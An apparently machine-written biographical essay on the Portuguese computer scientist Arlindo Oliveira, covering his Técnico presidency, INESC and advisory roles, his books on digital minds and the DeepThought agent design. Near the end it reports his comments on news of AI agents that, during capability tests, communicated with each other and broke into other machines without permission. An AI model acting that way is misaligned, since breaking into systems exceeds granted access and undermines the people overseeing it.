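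According to the annex, a School Council of 15 people elected the school's president. Nine of them represented teachers and researchers, two represented students, one represented other staff, and three came from outside the school. The president represents the school and has the highest responsibility for managing it. A Management Council shares the work. It includes the vice-presidents, the chief administrator and members whom the president picks, with portfolios such as personnel, buildings or information technology. Science and teaching have their own councils. Students held 12 of the 24 seats on the Pedagogical Council, whose members a president had to persuade in order to reform teaching.

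Técnico elected Oliveira president in January 2012. On 24 July, the School Council approved the first annual report submitted to it in his term, which covered the last year of his predecessor, Cruz Serra (Instituto Superior Técnico, 2012). Oliveira remained president until December 2019.

In 2017, after more than five years as president, he won another term, which began on 6 November. Instituto Superior Técnico announced that the School Assembly had elected him. In 2011 the Assembly had 60 members: 30 teachers and researchers, 20 students and 10 other staff. Under the 2011 rules, however, the president was elected by the School Council, a smaller body that also includes professors, students and staff. Either the rules had changed or the announcement named the wrong body.

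That is better evidence than the 2020 brochure, which says the presidency showed "great dynamism" and left Técnico more modern, more open to society and internationally prestigious. The brochure names no reforms or buildings from those eight years and gives no budget or student numbers. A school honouring its last president is also unlikely to dwell on disputes. The brochure is a fair guide to how Técnico wanted to remember him, but it doesn't show what he changed.

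The largest change to the school's position in those years came in 2013, when the Technical University of Lisbon, which included Técnico, merged with the University of Lisbon. Oliveira had to lead the school through the merger, but he did not have the authority to decide whether it happened.

During his eight years as president of Técnico, he also chaired two associations attached to the school, one for its development and one for research, according to the CV from Caixa Geral de Depósitos. He was on the board of the company Taguspark from 2012 to 2014, and on the board of an association for Lisbon's academic medical centre from 2017 to 2019. In 2019, ten years after leaving the presidency of INESC-ID, he was one of the six members of its General Council, which appointed the institute's board.

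### INESC

According to the Macau CV, Oliveira had also been on INESC's board since 2009, throughout his time in Técnico's leadership. Sources date the start of his INESC presidency to either December 2020 or 2021. The dates are compatible, since news of the appointment was out by 18 December 2020 and the CV lists him as a board member until 2020 and as president from 2021. He was still in the post on 18 June 2026, when INESC's *News* (2026) referred to him as the chairman.

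INESC's notice introducing its new board lists five institutes: INESC Coimbra, INESC-ID, INOV, INESC MN and INESC TEC. INESC has less control over at least one of them, INESC-ID, than the word "parent" suggests. It holds a minority share in INESC-ID and two of the six seats on the institute's General Council, so INESC's president cannot appoint the institute's leaders without support from Técnico or the researchers.

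INESC is partly a landlord and service provider for INESC-ID, which has its headquarters in INESC's building in Lisbon. According to its 2019 report, INESC-ID buys budgeting, finance, legal, infrastructure and computer network services from the group. It runs its own offices for personnel, project applications and technology transfer.

The institutes also deal with funders separately. FCT's figures for 2007 to 2011 list INESC-ID and the Porto institute as separate associate laboratories, and the Coimbra institute as an ordinary research unit. INESC-ID gets its research money from FCT, the European Commission and the national innovation agency, among others.

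This makes it hard to credit INESC's president with what the group achieves. INESC's news page for May and June 2026 includes SAIL, an artificial intelligence laboratory with €27.2 million from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. SAIL is a project of INESC-ID, which has its own president, Inês Lynce. The page also includes a robot from INESC TEC that is due to spend two weeks on the seabed in 2027. Two of the other three items are interviews with Oliveira about AI. Much of the president's work that outsiders see seems to be speaking for the group in public.

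### European networks and advice

Most of Oliveira's policy posts gave him influence but no power to make decisions, so the best way to judge them is by whether they produced any work credited to him.

The most operational of these roles was at ELIXIR, the European network of national nodes that share biological data and software. He became head of the Portuguese node in 2015, while president of Técnico, after a nomination to the board of FCT. ELIXIR reported that he replaced José Pereira Leal, who had stepped down to focus on coordinating Portugal's national bioinformatics infrastructure. According to the Macau CV, Oliveira held the role until 2018. The CV also lists a 2019 article on bio.tools, the network's searchable registry of life sciences software and databases. He is 31st of its 36 authors, so the article links him to one of the network's products but gives little indication of how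 much he contributed to it.

From 2014 to 2019 he was on the board of CESAER, an association of European engineering universities that includes Técnico. His term ended in the same year as his presidency of Técnico. Both CVs give the dates but don't describe his work on the board.

His next European role was on the International Advisory Board of STOA, the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. STOA dates from 1985 and analyses the economic, social and environmental effects of new technologies. In July 2020 its 27 members, all members of the Parliament, decided to appoint the board of outside experts. Oliveira was its only Portuguese member, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira is a newly appointed member of STOA's International Advisory Board*. The board's job was to advise STOA, which only informs the Parliament, but he expected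 the board to play "an important role in shaping European policies". The Caixa CV dates his membership from 2021 to 2024.

Oliveira co-wrote *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*, an expert report for the European Commission published on 15 April 2024 (INESC-ID, 2024).

A short speaker profile, Iscte Executive Education's *Arlindo Oliveira*, also lists him as Portugal's delegate to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, but gives no dates or duties for the role.

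### National AI strategy

In Portugal, Oliveira was a member of the National Council for Science, Technology and Innovation from 2022 to 2024 and of the Economic and Social Council in 2023 and 2024. His most substantial assignment for the Portuguese government began in July 2023, when Mário Campolargo, the secretary of state for digitalisation, picked a team to write national strategies for data and Web 3.0 (a loose term for internet services built on blockchains) and to revise the existing AI strategy. All three were to form part of the Digital Strategy 2030. According to an announcement by Instituto Superior Técnico, Oliveira coordinated the team and his Técnico colleague Miguel Pupo Correia led the work on Web 3.0.

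According to the Caixa CV, the assignment ended in December 2023, after six months, which is a short time for three strategies. The government's next AI plan was the National Artificial Intelligence Agenda, one of the initiatives in the National Digital Strategy it approved. The Agenda was due in early 2025.

Oliveira returned as an adviser in January 2025, when the government made him chair of a monitoring committee for the new agenda, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Técnico professor chairs advisory committee for artificial intelligence* (2025). The committee advises on drafting the agenda and carrying it out. It also oversees good practice in the development of large language models such as AMALIA, including whether they meet ethical and security principles. Researchers from Técnico, where Oliveira is a professor, contribute to AMALIA.

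INESC described him in June 2026 as a member of the agenda's steering committee. It said his interview that month covered the status of the AMALIA project and the lack of an integrated vision for using AI in public administration. If the state still lacked such a vision three years after he first took on its AI strategy, his advice had not yet had much effect in that area. Advisers cannot make a government act, so the government would be at least as responsible for this as he is.

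### Company boards

Oliveira has been a non-executive director of the bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos since 2020, after about a year on its digital advisory board. Non-executive directors supervise a company's managers but do not run its daily business. His Iscte profile lists postgraduate training in risk management at the business school INSEAD, which is relevant to supervising a bank.

His other company roles have been advisory. From 2015 to 2022 he advised HeartGenetics, the start-up that grew out of his bioinformatics group, and in 2019 and 2020 he advised two investment firms, Armilar Venture Partners and Indico Capital Partners. The bank's CV also lists him as a current adviser to the law firm Vieira de Almeida and the business confederation CIP, and as a member of an AI forum at the motorway operator Brisa.

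## Books, public commentary and honours

Oliveira's first book was a textbook, *Arquitectura de Computadores*, which he wrote with Guilherme Arroz and José Monteiro. Técnico's publishing house, IST Press, published it in 2007, and World Scientific published an English version, *Computer Architecture: Digital Circuits to Microprocessors*, in 2018. According to Instituto Superior Técnico, the Portuguese book was in its fourth edition by 2020 and the school was using it in its introductory courses on the subject. Because Técnico both publishes the book and teaches from it, some of the demand is guaranteed, so the number of editions doesn't show how widely other universities used it.

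### The Digital Mind

His best-known book, *The Digital Mind: How Science Is Redefining Humanity* (MIT Press, 2017), is for general readers. In it he asks whether the human brain is the only system that can host a mind, and he thinks it is not. Two accounts of the book set out his reasons: Bellantoni, in *The Digital Mind*, a 2017 review with the same title, and the summary that accompanies The MIT Press Podcast's *The Digital Mind*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

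1. Computers, living cells and brains all process information by carrying out algorithms, or series of instructions.
2. Natural selection, which Oliveira calls the ultimate algorithm, produced the nervous system. A mind can therefore arise without a designer.
3. What makes a human being a person with a mind is how the brain processes information, not what the brain consists of.
4. Nothing about the brain's biology prevents researchers, in principle, from reproducing that processing in silicon.
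5. Digital hardware could therefore host a mind.

One way to get there is whole-brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave like a real brain. Oliveira sees three obstacles. Even with exponential growth, computing power may take several more decades to reach the necessary level. The machine would also need a great deal of energy. Finally, researchers still understand the brain poorly, which Bellantoni thought might prove the hardest obstacle.

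Emulation avoids part of that problem, because copying a brain requires knowing its parts and how they behave, but not a full theory of thought. Someone still has to know which details matter. If the chemistry inside each neuron matters as well as the signals between neurons, the model has to include it and will need far more computing power and energy.

Oliveira starts with the Turing test as a way to recognise a digital mind. A machine passes if people talking to it cannot tell it from a human. He also points out that the test is biased towards human ways of thinking. Digital minds would probably have very different experiences from ours, and if they taught themselves, their methods might be as mysterious to us as our own thinking. A machine could therefore have a mind and still fail the test. In the last chapters he asks whether such a machine would count as a person and what rights it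 would have.

The third step is the most disputed. Someone can accept that a computer could do everything a brain does and still doubt that it would feel anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a sceptic about conscious AI, says in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that social or linguistic consensus cannot determine whether something is conscious. If he is right, the question would remain open even if a machine convinced everyone who talked to it that it was conscious.

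The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the fourth step because he thinks consciousness depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Oliveira called him an "undercover dualist", and the science writer Brian Clegg objected to this in Popular Science Books' *The Digital Mind* (2017). Clegg was right, since a dualist places the mind outside physics and Penrose looks for it in physics that nobody has worked out yet. Calling him a dualist also doesn't answer Penrose's argument. A better reply is that a warm, wet brain should destroy delicate quantum states too quickly for them to affect thought.

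Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that digital minds are possible. Oliveira went further and said it was difficult to argue that they will not come into existence. Clegg noticed that Oliveira applied the word "speculation" not to conscious AI but only to the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day improve itself at a runaway pace. Oliveira was not talking about the machines of the time, however. He gives the headline of a November 2017 interview with the magazine *Visão* as "Today's systems cannot be considered digital minds!"

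The two reviewers disagreed about how well the book reads. Bellantoni found it clear, accessible and often fascinating on neurons and brains, and highly recommended it. Clegg gave it three stars, called it an academic's idea of popular science and found the biology dull. He also pointed out two factual errors. Oliveira wrote that Charles Babbage developed the first working mechanical computer in the nineteenth century and that London's Science Museum displays a working version of it. Babbage never built that machine, the Analytical Engine, and the museum's machine is the Difference Engine No. 2, a calculator rather than a computer. The errors do not affect the main argument, and both reviewers thought the later chapters on digital minds raised interesting questions.

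IST Press published *Mentes digitais*, a Portuguese translation by Jorge Pereirinha Pires, in late 2017. The newspaper *Público* had printed most of the first chapter in advance. A second edition followed in 2018, and later a third.

### Later books for general readers

After *The Digital Mind*, the Lisbon-based Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos invited Oliveira to write a short book, *Inteligência Artificial* (2019). Técnico describes it as more or less a condensed version of the earlier book.

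*Ciência, Tecnologia e Sociedade* (2023) collects five years of his monthly columns for *Público*, which he edited and updated. Its 14 chapters range from energy and astrophysics to the metaverse, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira from DEI presented his new book*. The synopsis in INESC-ID's *Book presentation* (2023) gives the common theme as the idea that nobody now expects the future to look like the past, as people could for most of human history.

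The same foundation published *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa* in January 2025, and there is also an English edition. The book explains how generative AI works, its uses and its risks, and returns to the question of whether machines might one day have rights and obligations. INESC-ID's *Arlindo Oliveira and the Future of AI* reports that he wrote it because public perception had changed radically since his earlier essay, especially after ChatGPT. INESC-ID took its quotations from a chatbot that answers questions using the book's content, so they are not quite his own words.

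Oliveira has published five books, including the textbook, but profiles of him often give a lower number. Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos counted three in December 2023, when he had already published four. INESC-ID counts four in a profile that still lists him on STOA's advisory board, which he left in 2024, so the fourth is probably the collection of columns.

### Two shorter pieces on machine minds

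Oliveira wrote about conscious machines again in *A blueprint for conscious machines* (2022), a commentary in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The commentary discusses a paper in the same journal by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, as MindBlog's *The Conscious Turing Machine* (2022) noted.

*A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) proposed a mathematical model called the Conscious Turing Machine. It draws on Alan Turing's simple model of a computer and on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to that theory, many specialised brain processes work unconsciously and compete for a small shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to all the other processes, and that information is what the person is conscious of.

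Turing wanted to know what a machine could compute at all, so his model had no limits on time or memory. The Blums think these limits are essential to understanding consciousness and free will. They used their model to explain phenomena such as blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see, and found that their explanations agreed at a high level with neuroscience. This is modest support, because neuroscientists developed global workspace theory partly to explain such cases. The Blums offered the model for study and did not intend it to represent the brain. Nobody had built a conscious machine from it.

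A year later Oliveira put forward a design of his own with three Técnico colleagues, Mário Figueiredo, Tiago Domingos and Pedro Lima. Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues (2023), in *DeepThought*, began by arguing that a language model cannot have agency or motives by itself, however large it gets. Such a model estimates the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) from the c tokens before it:

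P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁, …, wᵢ₋c)

Only this window of text changes while someone uses the model, and it starts empty in each conversation. The model's weights stay fixed after training. The four authors list ten characteristics of an agent and find that language models clearly lack five of them: autonomy, goal-oriented behaviour, persistence, learning and purpose.

The argument from memory proves less than Oliveira and colleagues suggest. People who cannot form new memories still make choices and pursue a goal for the length of a conversation, so a short-lived state rules out lasting goals but not all goals. Developers can also add external memory. Oliveira and colleagues accepted that agents with such additions already showed several signs of agency, but thought these agents still lacked goals of their own, control over their attention and the ability to examine their own thinking.

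DeepThought is meant to supply all three. Besides global workspace theory, it uses complementary learning systems theory, according to which the hippocampus learns quickly from single events and the neocortex slowly builds up general knowledge. It also uses attention schema theory, in which the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. The system would work like this:

1. Separate models process language, images and sound, and another predicts what will happen in the world.
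2. A supervisor module, which contains the attention schema, picks out what deserves attention and broadcasts it to all the modules.
3. The system stores the sequence of things it attended to. It can later look back over this record and describe its own reasoning.
4. A reinforcement-learning module suggests actions to the supervisor, which may ignore them. The module earns a reward when its actions improve the predictions of the world model.

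The fourth step gives the system a form of curiosity. Suppose its error in predicting how a ball bounces falls from 0.5 to 0.3 after a few throws. If the reward equals the improvement, it earns 0.2. Watching static on a television earns nothing, because static never becomes easier to predict. A system rewarded for surprise alone might watch static forever.

The four authors did not build DeepThought or test any part of it. They also left open how to train the slow-learning models. This is a serious gap, because without training those models would be as fixed as the language models they criticised. The authors claimed only "properties akin to agency" and some features of self-examination for the result, not consciousness.

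### Public commentary

Instituto Superior Técnico's *In the Media*, a list that Oliveira keeps himself, has more than 120 entries from July 2017 to May 2026, most of them interviews, podcasts and talks about AI. Técnico's 2020 brochure says that *The Digital Mind* made him more prominent. The list does begin around the time the book came out, but he may have only started keeping it then. In March 2024 he told the Portuguese education magazine *Mais Educativa* that humans had total control over AI for the time being. He also said in the interview, published as *Entrevista*, that language models have no consciousness, emotions or free will, and that regulation should protect human rights without blocking the technology. He expected legislation to deal with any loss of control, which is his weakest answer, because laws bind people and companies and would be of little use against a system that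 neither controlled.

He was more guarded by 11 September 2026, when he spoke to the public broadcaster RTP after reports of AI agents acting without permission. In RTP's *Investigador português admite riscos conceptuais da IA e apela à regulamentação* (2026), he said there is no "zero risk" and called for regulation. He said some of the agents had decided to talk to one another and then to break into other machines, but he did not think this had happened entirely outside human control, since people had put the agents in that environment to test their abilities. He also said that agents have enough autonomy to act in the real world. This is compatible with the DeepThought paper, which denied autonomy to language models on their own but not to agents built around them.

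### Honours

Oliveira's earliest honour was a 1986 prize for the best student in electrical engineering and computer science at Técnico. This may be the prize the school mentions from the Portuguese branch of the IEEE, the international engineering association, for his degree results. He received a Fulbright fellowship in 1989. Most of the dates of his honours come from his CV at Caixa Geral de Depósitos.

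For research, he won the 2009 prize for excellence that the Technical University of Lisbon awarded with the bank Santander.

Técnico named him a Distinguished Professor in 2020, shortly after his presidency ended. It cited his exceptional contribution to the school's reputation, his scientific work on AI and his efforts to explain the subject to the public. The first reason makes the title partly a thank-you from his employer.

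Oliveira received two career awards in 2024, one from ACEPI, the Portuguese association for the digital economy, and the other from the energy company Galp and the Portuguese Academy of Engineering, of which he had been a member since 2015. According to his media list, the Ordem dos Engenheiros, the professional body for Portuguese engineers, also gave him its prize for computer science and engineering in September 2024.

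The Lisbon Academy of Sciences elected him a corresponding member in its section for information sciences and technologies on 18 June 2024. He also holds medals of merit from the municipalities of Montijo (2016) and Loures (2017). The CV doesn't give the reasons for the medals, but both date from his presidency of Técnico, which has a campus in Loures.
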